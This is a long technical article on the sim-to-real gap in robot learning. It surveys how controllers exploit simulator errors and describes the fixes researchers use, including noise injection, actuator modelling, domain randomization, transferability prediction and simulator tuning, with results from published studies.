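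Fixing one error in a simulator may only lead the search to exploit another. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The next result broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

An odd gait can come from a flawed reward rather than a physics error. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid ones that fell over. Such a body would also fall over in reality, so the fault lay in the reward.

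In most of these cases the result looked absurd or came too easily. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search but almost immediately got nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers, so he suspected the simulator's physics. An enormous braking force could overflow the variable that stored it, and the simulator then sometimes recorded zero force, and therefore no stress on the aircraft or its pilot. Lehman and colleagues don't report any of these exploits reaching a physical machine. But a gait that works only because the simulator omits a few milliseconds of delay can look normal on the screen, and the problem may not become apparent until a physical robot falls.

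### Noise as an early defence

In *Noise and the reality gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much adding noise to a simulator helps when evolving controllers for a real robot. Their robot, the Khepera, was a cylinder 5.8 cm across that moved on two wheels rather than legs. They measured how its sensors and wheels behaved and fitted a simulator to the measurements. They then evolved neural-network controllers at three noise levels: none, as much as they had observed on the robot, and twice as much. They made five runs at each level for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and steering towards a lamp. The match between simulated and real behaviour varied with the noise level and was very good when the noise was realistic.

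Without noise, a simulated sensor gives the same reading whenever the robot is in the same position, and a controller can score well by relying on that exact reading. With noise, the reading varies, so relying on it works only some of the time, and a controller that responds to broad differences, such as near and far, scores better. Doubling the noise tested a further suggestion, that a controller able to cope with more noise than the real robot has might also cope with the simulator's other flaws.

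These results call for some caution because Jakobi and colleagues judged the match between simulated and real behaviour themselves, using subjective marks. They also pointed out that the Khepera, with its extremely accurate motors, is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots. Adding noise to a simulator also doesn't supply an effect the simulator leaves out, such as the delay in the motor example.

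### Predicting which gaits will transfer

Another approach is to leave the simulator unchanged and learn where to trust it. Jakobi and colleagues describe an early experiment by Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi in which controllers evolved in simulation transferred badly to the Khepera robot, but a few more generations of evolution on the robot itself produced robust ones. However, evolution has to test many candidates, and a physical robot can test only one at a time.

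*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) introduces the transferability approach, a way to get more information from each real trial. Researchers run a few of the simulated gaits on the robot, record how far each one departs from its simulation, and fit a model to these differences. The model takes a short description of a gait and returns a score for how well its simulation matches reality, even if nobody has tried that gait on the robot. This assumes that similar gaits go wrong in similar ways.

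The search now has two objectives, a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch. It keeps every gait that no other gait beats on both. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the search has found three gaits:

| Gait | Distance in simulation (m) | Predicted mismatch (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 3 |

Gait B goes further than C and has a smaller predicted mismatch, so the search drops C. It keeps A, which goes furthest, and B, which has the smallest predicted mismatch. An engineer would probably try B on the robot. A search that optimized only distance would have returned A.

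The method doesn't require anyone to know why the simulator is wrong, so it can steer away from structural errors such as a missing delay. Varying the simulator's parameters can't do this. But the method can't find a gait that walks well on the robot and falls over in simulation, because such a gait scores badly on both objectives. The predicted mismatch is also an estimate based on few trials, so a search that minimizes it can exploit its errors too.

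In *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied the approach to a small humanoid robot, the DARwIn-OP. They optimized gaits for predicted transfer to the real robot and for other measures of walking, which they computed only in simulation.

### A better motor model for the Minitaur

Reinforcement learning let researchers train far more flexible gaits, and they had to look harder at what their simulators left out. Tan and colleagues worked with the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors that drive its legs directly. Their first simulator left out the delay and lacked a realistic motor model. Training in it produced a slow walk in simulation, but the real Minitaur fell immediately.

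The fault in the motor model was a matter of timing. Bullet, the physics engine, finds the force that makes a motor's angle and speed satisfy the command at the end of each time step. A real motor controller can react only to the angle and speed it has just measured. With large gains, a simulated motor can therefore remain steady where a real one oscillates. Tan and colleagues replaced Bullet's method with the equations of an ideal direct-current motor:

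current = (supplied voltage − K × speed) / R

torque = K × current

R is the motor's electrical resistance and K is a constant from its specification. A turning motor generates a voltage of K × speed that opposes the supply, so at a given supply voltage it draws less current and produces less torque the faster it turns.

These equations still overstated the motor's strength, because the torque of a real motor levels off as the current rises. The real robot often sank down or could not lift its feet when it ran controllers that had worked in simulation. Tan and colleagues therefore added a curve that levels off in the same way. They also added the delay they had measured for the walking controller and a shorter delay of 3 milliseconds for the microcontroller that drives the motors.

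In the corrected simulator, training produced a gallop instead of a slow walk. It reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot, where it used 35% less power than the manufacturer's handcrafted gallop at nearly the same speed. A trot was slightly faster on the robot (0.60 m/s) than in simulation (0.50 m/s). Simulator errors can also hide good behaviour. Tan and colleagues suspect that training originally produced the slow walk because Bullet's motor model damped movement too strongly, which would have made a fast gait look worse than it was.

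To test how much the corrections mattered, Tan and colleagues trained 100 trotting controllers in each of three ways: in the original simulator, in the original simulator with random pushes to make them more robust, and in the corrected simulator with random pushes. They ran the three controllers with the highest simulated returns from each group on the robot, three times each. Those from the original simulator did well in simulation but poorly on the robot, even when trained with pushes, while those from the corrected simulator did about equally well in both. The team found that learned controllers worked on the robot only when the simulator included both the motor model and the delay.

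Another of their comparisons shows the reversal of ranking that defines exploitation. One group of controllers received four measurements of the body's tilt and how fast it was changing. Another group also received the eight motor angles. On average, the second group scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot, so an engineer choosing by simulated return would have picked the worse design. Tan and colleagues believe that with twelve measurements the robot more often meets combinations of readings that training did not cover.

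### A learned actuator for ANYmal

A few equations describe the Minitaur's motors well because the motors drive the legs directly. ANYmal, a robot the size of a medium dog, is harder to model because each of its twelve joints has a series-elastic actuator, in which the motor moves the joint through a spring. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee et al., 2019) compares three ways of simulating these actuators by training a walking controller with each, using the same procedure.

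The simplest model assumed that an actuator delivers any commanded torque instantly. The analytical model combined the control code that runs inside the actuator with physical parameters from experiments and design drawings. The team spent more than a week adjusting its delay, damping and friction by hand. With the controllers from either model, the robot's limbs shook violently and it fell before completing a single step. Hwangbo and colleagues think the probable cause was delay. The analytical model included several delays, but these are hard to set by hand because the response time of a spring-driven joint depends on the size of the movement.

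Their third model was a small neural network fitted to measurements. It predicts each joint's torque from the joint's speed and the gap between its commanded and actual angles, both taken at the present moment and at 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. This short history lets the network account for delays and for internal states that no sensor measures.

To collect the data, the team had the robot move its feet up and down at 1 to 25 cycles a second while people disturbed it by hand. All twelve actuators supplied data at once, so less than four minutes of recording produced more than a million samples. The wide range of frequencies was necessary because, with a narrower range, the fitted model produced unnatural oscillations even during training.

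The table gives the average torque error in newton-metres, for actuators that can produce at most 40:

| Actuator model | Data held back from fitting | Movements of trained controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Instant torque | 3.55 | 5.74 |
| Learned network | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The network's error was about 30% higher when trained controllers were moving the robot than on held-out data similar to the data the network was fitted to. The held-out test therefore understated the error, but the difference was too small to matter in this case.

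With the learned actuator model, the gap between simulation and robot nearly closed. The robot's average speed differed from the commanded speed by 2.2%, about one percentage point more than in simulation. A controller trained for high speed reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on the robot, 25% above ANYmal's previous record, and it used the actuators' full torque. Another controller learned to get up after a fall and succeeded from all nine starting positions tested. The team used the controllers for more than three months without modification, although hardware changes in that time added about 2 kg to the robot and included a new drive with a spring three times as stiff.

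Hwangbo and colleagues also varied the robot's masses and dimensions during training, a form of domain randomization. This was not enough by itself, since controllers trained the same way with two of the actuator models failed. Because only the actuator model differed, the comparison is good evidence that the actuator model was responsible, although it doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. It also doesn't show how much of the failure was exploitation, because the team reported no robot trials of lightly trained controllers from the poor simulators. The same is true of the Minitaur's first fall.

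The method requires a robot that can measure torque at its joints. The network also treats each actuator as independent of the others, an assumption that would not hold for hydraulic actuators that share a supply of pressurized fluid.

### When realism gets in the way

Researchers are still working on actuator models. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) presents a refined model as a way to make four-legged robots run faster. Teams now put much of their effort into measuring the robot and fitting the simulator to it. *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper by Kyle Morgenstein and colleagues at the humanoid robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, credits this practice with allowing teams to push robots to their mechanical and electrical limits, and cites work from 2025 on the four-legged robot Spot. But it argues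 that trying to match reality can also make controllers harder to train.

The argument depends on the start of training, when the controller tries random target angles for the joints. On a light robot this produces a rapid stutter, which soon turns into quick steps, and the robot learns to stand and walk from there. A heavy humanoid needs higher gains (more torque per degree of error) to hold its limbs up. The paper estimates that the necessary gain is proportional to mass times length. If every dimension grows by a factor c, the robot's mass grows by c³ and the gain by c⁴. The torque of a standard motor grows with its volume, so only by c³.

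A robot twice as large therefore needs 16 times the gain but has only 8 times the torque, so a random target half as far from the current angle is enough to reach the motor's torque limit. Random exploration then hits this limit repeatedly, and training needs many more trials. An engineer can lower the gains in the simulator to make learning easier, but then the controller transfers poorly to the robot.

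Morgenstein and colleagues also explain why teams get tied to one realistic simulator. Physics engines solve the equations differently, so the values for friction, rotor inertia and delay that make one engine match the robot may not make another match it. The simulator that matched their robot lacked training features that a different one had.

The team proposes training two controllers in different simulators. The first trains in an easy simulator, built with IsaacLab, that has low gains and leaves out delay, joint friction, and limits on torque and joint speed. During this training, a neural network learns to predict the robot's next posture. The second controller then trains in the physics engine MuJoCo, on a model that the team has checked against the real robot, and earns reward for following the predicted postures. Only the motion carries over, so the second controller has to find its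 own motor commands. The team ran this controller on Apptronik's Apollo humanoid without further training on the robot.

The easy simulator leaves out the kinds of effect that Tan and Hwangbo's teams had to add, but the two findings are compatible because the controller used on the robot has trained with those effects. If the first controller learned a movement that depends on unlimited torque, the second could not follow it closely and would earn less reward. However, the second controller can still learn to exploit any errors that remain in the MuJoCo model.

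There is much less hardware evidence for this objection than for better actuator models. The paper does not report how many trials were run, how fast the robot walked, or how the controller compares with one trained in the realistic simulator from the start. The Apollo trial shows that the two-stage method can produce a working controller, but not that realism had made learning difficult. Realism helped on the Minitaur, where training found the gallop only after Tan and colleagues had corrected the motor model. The scaling argument could explain the difference, because the Minitaur is small and light. A direct test would train the same heavy humanoid both ways, with equal computing time, and compare the two controllers on the robot.

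## Ball and pole balancers, and training on randomized simulators

A walking robot has so many joints and contacts with the ground that the cause of a fall is hard to trace. In their 2019 study of simulation optimization bias, Muratore and colleagues tested controllers on two simpler machines, both laboratory rigs made by Quanser. In the ball balancer, two motors tilt a plate to bring a ball to rest at the plate's centre. In the cart-pole, a motor drives a cart along a rail to keep a hinged pole upright. The controllers were small neural networks that set the motor voltages 500 times a second.

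The team built a nominal model of each rig from its equations of motion and the manufacturer's values for quantities such as masses and motor constants. Some controllers trained only on this model, and others trained on randomized versions of it. All of them trained with simulated sensor noise, so its presence can't explain the differences between them.

On the real ball balancer, the team tested each controller in 40 four-second runs, starting the ball five times from each of eight points at the same distance from the centre. On the cart-pole, each learned controller had ten runs, in which a separate controller swung the pole up and the learned controller then had to balance it for eight seconds.

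The controllers trained on the nominal model solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in all but two runs on the ball balancer and in every run on the cart-pole. The controllers trained on randomized simulators transferred to the hardware in most cases without further training.

### How randomization works

In domain randomization, the training program draws a value for each uncertain parameter, builds a simulator with those values, and runs the controller in it. After repeating this many times, it adjusts the controller to raise the average return over all the simulators.

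For the ball balancer, most of the randomized quantities had a standard deviation of about 20% of their nominal value. The friction between ball and plate varied over a 40-fold range, and the delay before a command took effect could be up to 60 milliseconds. The team also varied gravity by 20%. Although the value of gravity in a laboratory is known, varying it covers other errors that change how fast the ball accelerates.

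Muratore and colleagues varied one parameter at a time in simulation and ran each controller 360 times at each setting. The controllers from the nominal model coped with a narrower range of masses, friction values and delays than the others. Varying the radius of a small gear on the motor made no difference to how the controllers compared.

EPOpt, one of the randomized methods, optimizes performance on the fifth of the simulators where the controller does worst, rather than average performance across all of them. It performed somewhat worse at the nominal parameter values but better in hard cases such as low friction.

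### SPOTA, a rule for when to stop

The team's own method, Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment (SPOTA), keeps adding simulators until a test suggests that the controller no longer depends much on which ones it trained on. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw some simulators at random (five in the first round) and train a controller on them. This is the candidate.
2. Train 20 reference controllers, each on its own fresh draw (one simulator each in the first round). Each starts from the candidate's settings.
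3. Run the candidate and each reference controller in the simulators that the reference trained on, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. The performance gap is the reference's return minus the candidate's.
4. If a gap is negative, the reference's training failed to match the candidate. Look for a better reference controller for that simulator, and if there is none, count the gap as zero.
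5. Estimate how large the average gap could plausibly be, using the bootstrap. This means drawing from the list of gaps at random, with repeats allowed, until there is a new list of the same length, and taking its average. After 1,000 repetitions, the upper bound is twice the original average minus the 5th percentile of the new averages. If the gaps average 40 and the 5th percentile is 31, the bound is 49.
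6. Stop if the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and train a new candidate.

The reference controllers have an advantage, since they trained on the very simulators used for the comparison. The earlier example of three gaits on grippy and slippery floors shows how this affects the test. If each reference trains on a single floor, it always learns the gait that scores 10 there. The careful gait, which scores 6 on either floor, then trails by 4 every time, and the long stride trails by 0 or 10. With more floors per reference, the expected gaps are:

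| Floors per reference | Careful gait | Long stride |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Each entry is the simulation optimization bias plus the gait's true shortfall, which is 0 for the careful gait and 1 for the long stride. With a threshold of 1, even the careful gait would fail the test at first, but on average it passes at five floors, while the long stride never passes.

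On the simulated rigs, a controller can earn at most one point per step, and a run has 2,000 steps or more. The thresholds were 50 points for the ball balancer and 60 for the cart-pole, and the final bounds were about 46 and 55.

This assurance takes a lot of simulation, because every round trains 21 controllers and only a fifth of the simulated experience goes into the one that will run the machine. The test also depends on good references. If their training gets stuck, the gaps look small and a poor candidate can pass. As Muratore and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can guarantee that a real machine belongs to the distribution the engineer chose.

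The hardware results are stronger evidence for randomization than for the stopping rule, because the paper reports that the randomized approaches transferred in most cases both with and without the rule.

### Exploitation or fragility?

Muratore and colleagues describe the problem as controllers exploiting simulator errors. Their trials are also consistent with ordinary mismatch between training and test conditions, since a controller trained with only one value of friction may perform poorly with another.

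The results give some sign that the controllers' ranking in simulation reversed on the machines. Training on the nominal model maximizes the score on that model, and EPOpt gave up part of that score, but it was the nominal controllers that failed on the machines. This fits the formal definition of exploitation, but it doesn't show that further optimization on the nominal model made a controller worse. Testing that would require trials on the rig with controllers saved earlier in the nominal training.

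The team also did not establish which error was to blame. For the ball balancer, they suspected friction and described a test: training on several nominal models with different friction values. They did not run it because, if friction was not the cause, they would have had to repeat the test for one parameter after another. On the cart-pole, every controller did worse than in simulation, including those trained on randomized simulators. The team attributed this to effects missing from their equations where the cart's gear meets the rail, such as heavy wear on the plastic gear.

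Training on a single model sometimes works. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained two cart-pole controllers without randomization. One had to balance the pole, and earned a reward for each step in which the cart stayed within 20 cm of the centre and the pole within about 11 degrees of upright. Training ended once it managed this for 20 seconds in 95% of simulated runs. On the real machine, it recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees.

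The other controller had to swing the pole up from hanging, and its reward kept increasing the sooner it got the pole upright. It also succeeded in simulation. On the physical machine, it flipped the motor voltage between nearly +10 and −10 volts in less than a twentieth of a second. The cart slipped, its plastic wheel broke, and the run ended after about two seconds.

The equations don't model wheel slip, and the reward slightly penalized high voltage but not reversing it, so these reversals had almost no downside in simulation. This looks much more like exploitation than the failures on the ball balancer do. The balancing task also stopped rewarding improvement once the pole was roughly upright, which may matter because it gave the search little reason to keep optimizing in ways that exploited the model's errors. But the two tasks also differ in difficulty and training algorithm, so comparing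 them can't show whether this mattered. Xu and Tran suspected signal noise and model mismatch.

They fixed this by adding a filter that smooths the voltage and by randomizing the simulator's parameters over ranges that widened during training. The new controller swung the pole high enough for the balancing controller to take over in every experiment. The filter is the part that deals with the missing physics. It keeps the controller away from the commands that cause the slip, although it doesn't model the slip itself.

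### Removing randomization piece by piece

OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) had already tested randomization on much more complicated hardware, a five-fingered robot hand that turns a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one rotation, or reached 50 successes in a row. The team trained five controllers, each with a different part of the randomization left out, and gave each ten trials on the same hand. They interleaved the trials in case the hand changed as it wore.

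| Training simulator | Median successes | Best trial |
|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 13 | 50 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 45 |
| No randomized physics | 2 | 7 |
| No added effects | 2 | 16 |
| No randomization at all | 0 | 6 |

The "added effects" were ones the basic simulator lacked, including slack in the joints, delayed and noisy actions, brief losses of tracking, and small random forces on the block. Leaving them out worsened the median as much as leaving out the randomized physics. So part of the improvement credited to randomization came from adding missing effects to the simulator, much as teams working on walking robots did when they modelled the actuators.

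With one controller per row and ten trials each, small differences in the table mean little, but the fall from 13 to 0 is hard to attribute to chance. Even the fully randomized controller did much worse on the hand than in simulation, with a median of 13 against 50. Some failures involved effects nobody had modelled, such as the edge of an object catching in a screw hole. The system could turn a ball only a few times before failing, perhaps because the team had not randomized the parameters for rolling.

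Robustness also required a lot of computation. Learning the task took about three simulated years without randomization and about 100 with it. The controller had a memory, and some of the extra training seems to have gone into learning to identify which simulator it was in. After it had handled a block for five seconds, whether the block was larger or smaller than average could be predicted from its internal state in 80% of cases.

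### How wide the ranges should be

Engineers who randomize a simulator hope the real machine will fall somewhere inside the simulated range. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites some theory on this: a 2021 bound on the loss from uniform randomization and later results on its learning efficiency in linear systems. But as far as Xu and Tran know, every proven bound on the gap between simulation and reality assumes, at minimum, a finite set of actions, and most robot motors accept a continuous range of commands.

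Very wide ranges can hurt performance, because a controller that has to cope with very different machines tends to be cautious on all of them. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three widths for a humanoid's walking controller. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 with the ranges the paper adopted, and 0.27 with wide ones.

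Training scores don't help much in choosing how widely to randomize a simulator's parameters. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balances a pendulum. Controllers trained with fixed parameters averaged 428 points during training, against 398 for those trained with masses, inertias and motor response times varied by up to 10%. But on 1,000 new runs with varied parameters, the fixed-parameter controller scored 440 points and the randomized one 643. These runs favoured the randomized controller because they used the same parameter ranges as its training, and neither controller was tested on a real quadrotor. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), by contrast, reports that randomizing one parameter, the actuator gains, brought no clear benefit on a real robot.

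Lee advises measuring the important dynamics first, then randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty, using plausible ranges and accounting for dependencies between parameters, such as heavier blocks usually being larger. This avoids making the controller robust to machines that could not exist.

Automatic domain randomization instead chooses the width of the ranges during training, starting narrow and widening each range when the controller reaches a set level of success. *DeXtreme* (2022) used it to train a cheaper four-fingered hand to turn a cube using camera vision. Its best run reached 112 successes in a row. With runs capped at 50 successes, as in OpenAI's trials, it averaged 23, compared with 15 for OpenAI's vision-based controller on a different hand. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) still uses the method for the same task, widening the ranges of sensor noise, delays and physical properties.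 The method saves an engineer from setting every range manually, but it widens the ranges according to how well the controller performs in simulation, which doesn't show whether they include the real machine's properties.

No choice of randomization ranges can add an effect that the simulator leaves out. Two other approaches therefore leave the simulator's errors uncorrected and use a limited number of real trials to compensate for them.

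### Tuning the simulator for the controller it produces

Engineers usually fit a simulator to predict well. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, argue that this is the wrong target if the aim is a good controller. They adjust the simulator's parameters until the controller trained in it performs best in reality, even if the predictions get worse.

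The delay-free motor simulator shows how this can work. Suppose it has one adjustable number, the strength *s* of the motor, so that a correction of size *k* times the error changes the simulated error by *s·k* times its value. Training in this simulator always finds the gain *k* = 1/*s*, which removes the whole error in one step. The real motor has a strength of 1 and a delay of one step. The author's own calculation gives:

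| Simulated strength *s* | Gain found by training | Total error on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.28 |
| 2.6 | 0.38 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.99 |

The correct motor strength gives the worst controller in the table. A simulator that makes the motor 2.6 times too strong gives a nearly optimal gain, because the exaggerated strength discourages large corrections, as the missing delay would have. A wrong parameter can therefore compensate for a missing effect, at least for this task.

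Trying many values of *s*, with a full training run for each, would be slow. Anand and colleagues instead calculate which way to move the simulator's parameters. Write θ for these parameters, φ for the controller's settings, and g(φ, θ) for the direction in which training would next change the controller. When training has converged, g = 0. If θ then changes slightly, g is no longer zero, and φ has to shift until it is. The implicit function theorem gives the size of this shift:

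dφ/dθ = −(∂g/∂φ)⁻¹ · (∂g/∂θ).

For the motor at *s* = 1, raising the simulated strength by 1% lowers the trained gain by 1%. Runs on the real machine show that a lower gain improves the return, so the outer loop raises *s*. The inner loop then trains the controller a little further in the new simulator, and the process repeats. The inner loop does not have to finish each time, as long as the controller changes faster than the simulator.

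The published tests are small, and all of them use a second simulator in place of reality. In the most realistic one, the training simulator started with half the quadcopter's true mass, and the resulting controller made the "real" quadcopter hover in the wrong place. Tuning the simulator removed most of the error, even though the mass settled at a value that was still wrong. Fine-tuning the controller directly on the "real" quadcopter also reduced the gap, so the example doesn't show that adjusting the simulator is the better use of real trials. Anand and colleagues argue for adjusting the simulator because a few physical parameters are easier to adjust than a large network, and because the tuned simulator can be used for more training.

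The method finds only a local optimum, and it needs a simulator flexible enough that at least one setting produces a good controller. The early real trials could also strain the equipment. In the motor example, the first trial would use the gain that makes the shaft shake.

### Transferring exploration instead of the solution

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, leave the simulator unchanged but rely less on its accuracy. They train controllers in simulation to try many different things, run those controllers on the robot to collect data, and learn the task from the data. They reason that reaching for an object and bumping it about takes less precision than completing a task with it, so exploratory behaviour should still work on the robot even when simulator errors cause the controller that performs best in simulation to fail.

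A controller that is optimal in the simulator has only a weak performance guarantee when used without changes on the real system. If the simulator's probabilities are off by at most ε at every step, and a run has H steps worth up to one point each, the controller may score as much as 2H²ε points below the best possible one. For 100 steps and an error of 0.001, that is 20 points out of 100.

Training on the real system may not recover the loss. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a task in which the simulator is wrong only about what happens at the end of one long sequence. To discover the error, a controller has to choose action A at every step, but the controller that is optimal in simulation always chooses B. With 20 steps, a learner that deviates from the optimum at random would make the necessary 19 choices in a row about once in half a million runs, at best. A controller trained in simulation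 to visit as many situations as possible reaches the end of the sequence easily, because the simulator is accurate until the last step.

They prove that, under certain conditions, the number of real trials this strategy needs grows only polynomially with the length of the run, while simpler strategies can need exponentially many. The simulator's error must be below a limit that shrinks as the runs get longer and the number of available actions grows. Within that limit, the final controller can come as close to the true optimum as the engineer likes, however wrong the simulated optimum was. The bound on the number of trials grows with the 16th power of the number of steps, so it doesn't help a laboratory estimate how many trials to plan.

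In the practical test, a robot arm had to push a puck from the centre of a table to its edge. Controllers trained in a simulator with randomized table friction and noisy measurements still failed on the real arm. Wagenmaker and colleagues then tried two ways of training on real experience, six times each. Continuing to train the simulated solution on data it collected itself never succeeded, but training on data collected by 15 exploratory controllers from the same simulator succeeded all six times.

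In a simulated hammering task, with the nail's position and stiffness well outside the training ranges, practising from the simulated solution worked, but more slowly and with a lower final success rate. The approach loses the main advantage of training in simulation, which is that the first real run can already be good. The robot has to practise, partly with random actions, which is acceptable for an arm pushing a puck but not for a machine that one bad run could wreck.

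## Indoor robots that slid along simulated walls

Robotics groups also use simulators to compare finished controllers, and some competitions rank their entries this way. If the simulator has an error that controllers can exploit, the ranking may favour the entry that exploits it best. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether navigation controllers that score higher in simulation also do better on a robot. It used Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, with nearly the same settings as the 2019 Habitat Challenge competition.

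### The same room, scanned and real

The task was to drive to a given point in an unfamiliar room without a map. At each step, the controller received a camera image and the direction and distance to the goal. It then moved forward 25 cm, turned 30 degrees left or right, or stopped. A run succeeded if the controller stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

Kadian and colleagues trained nine controllers by reinforcement learning in scans of other buildings, varying the camera input and the simulator settings. They then arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre test room, scanned each layout, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Each controller drove five routes three times in each layout, both in the simulator and in the real room on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The 405 robot runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated test took less than a minute.

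Each controller therefore had a simulated score and a real one. The team measured how well the two agreed using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the nine pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if they show no linear relationship. They calculated it for the success rate and for path efficiency, where a failed run scores 0 and a successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken.

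In simulation, all but one of the controllers succeeded almost every time. On the robot, their success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

### A shortcut through the wall

One cause was Habitat's rule for collisions. When a simulated robot drove into an obstacle, it slid along the surface, whereas the LoCoBot's bump sensors make it stop on contact. A simulated robot could therefore slide around a corner where the real one would get stuck. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from the robot's starting point to its end point. If the robot slid around an obstacle, that line could pass through it, making the recorded route shorter than any a real robot could drive. A separate group reported in *Out of the Box* (2021) that its Habitat-trained agents also often slid along walls.

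Kadian and colleagues then looked for the test settings that gave the highest correlation, leaving the nine controllers unchanged. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no movement error. The competition settings had no movement error either, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding:

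| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Correlation for path efficiency | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs ranked differently on the robot, by path efficiency (of 36) | 9 | 5 |

### What the correlation means for choosing a controller

If scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation is also a shrinkage factor. A controller that scores one standard deviation above average in simulation will on average score 0.18 standard deviations above average on the robot in the first case and 0.84 in the second. The simulator would rank two randomly picked controllers correctly about 56% of the time in the first case and about 82% in the second.

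The correlation describes the whole group of controllers, but an engineer usually wants only the best one. The same controller scored highest for path efficiency in simulation, with sliding on and off, and on the robot, where it scored 0.74. With sliding on, however, it scored 0.81 in simulation, while two controllers that scored only 0.61 and 0.58 on the robot scored 0.80. Different results in a few test runs could have put one of them first. With sliding off, the best controller led the runner-up by 0.06.

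The correlation also depends on which controllers are compared. It tends to be higher for a varied group than for the similar candidates left at the end of development, which are harder to rank.

### How much of the error was exploitation

Kadian and colleagues call the sliding "cheating" and write that such controllers fail disastrously on a real robot. But in their published results, the three controllers trained with sliding on had a higher average path efficiency on the robot (0.61) than the six trained with it off (0.55). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding, because only the six trained with random movement errors.

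A further simulated test, which used scans of furnished homes and other buildings, provides better evidence of exploitation. Switching off sliding reduced average path efficiency from 0.61 to 0.34 for the controllers trained with it, and from 0.63 to 0.46 for those trained without it. The larger drop suggests that the first group had learned to rely on sliding.

The second group of controllers had never trained with sliding, so their drop can't come from learning to use it. Sliding helps any controller that brushes against a wall, so part of the inflated score came from ordinary mismatch between the simulator and reality. Among these six controllers alone, the correlation for path efficiency in the test room, calculated from the published scores, still rises from 0.61 to 0.92 when sliding is off. The collision rule would therefore have distorted the ranking even if no controller had learned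 to exploit it.

### Would the better correlation last?

The team chose the new settings using the same nine controllers, robot and room on which it reported the improvement. Choosing the best of 22 combinations on so few data points tends to overstate the correlation, another example of the optimizer's curse. There is a physical reason to trust turning off sliding, since the real robot stops at walls. The result for movement error is harder to trust, because the simulator predicted best with perfect movement even though real robots move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error may not have matched real conditions.

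Nine controllers are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for a measured value of 0.84 runs from about 0.4 to 0.97. The room was also easy to simulate. The robot's sensors could easily detect the cardboard boxes, but the thin legs of tables and chairs are easier to miss. Scan quality mattered too, since deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces reduced the correlation by 23%. The team had no robot results from another building, so the study doesn't show whether the settings would work elsewhere.

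Controllers retrained in the corrected simulator can learn to exploit any errors that remain. The correlation of 0.84 was measured on existing controllers, so it may not hold for controllers trained in the corrected simulator for longer or with a better algorithm. Six of the nine had trained without sliding, and the corrected simulator ranked them well, which is somewhat reassuring. But a team that retrains its controllers would need to run some of the new ones on the robot and recalculate the correlation.

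### Less physical detail and better transfer

Researchers usually correct a simulator by adding detail, but Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tried removing it in *Rethinking Sim2Real*. They trained controllers to guide four-legged robots through buildings by choosing a speed and direction once a second. In the detailed version of the simulator, a second program turned each command into joint torques, and the Bullet physics engine calculated the legs' motion and contacts with the ground 240 times a second. The simple version moved the robot directly to where the command would take it, or left it in place if it would hit something.

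The team then ran the controllers on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby that was not in the training data. Spot's built-in software moved the legs. Each type of controller had 15 runs. Those trained in the simple simulator reached the goal every time. Those trained in the detailed versions reached it in 40% of runs for Habitat and about 67% for iGibson, another simulator of building interiors.

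A less detailed simulation can have fewer errors to exploit, because a controller can exploit an error only if its actions trigger it. In the detailed version, every command passes through simulated legs and feet, so an error in the contact forces can make a bad command look good. The simple version has no contact forces, so it can't have this error, and the manufacturer's software handles those forces on the real robot.

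However, two other explanations fit Truong and colleagues' results at least as well. The simple simulator ran so much faster that, in one comparison, its controllers had ten times as much practice in less than half the training time. The controllers trained in the detailed simulator also drove slowly, probably because the simulated robots could become unstable at speeds that the real Spot handled well. If so, the simulator's error discouraged good driving rather than giving the controllers something to exploit.

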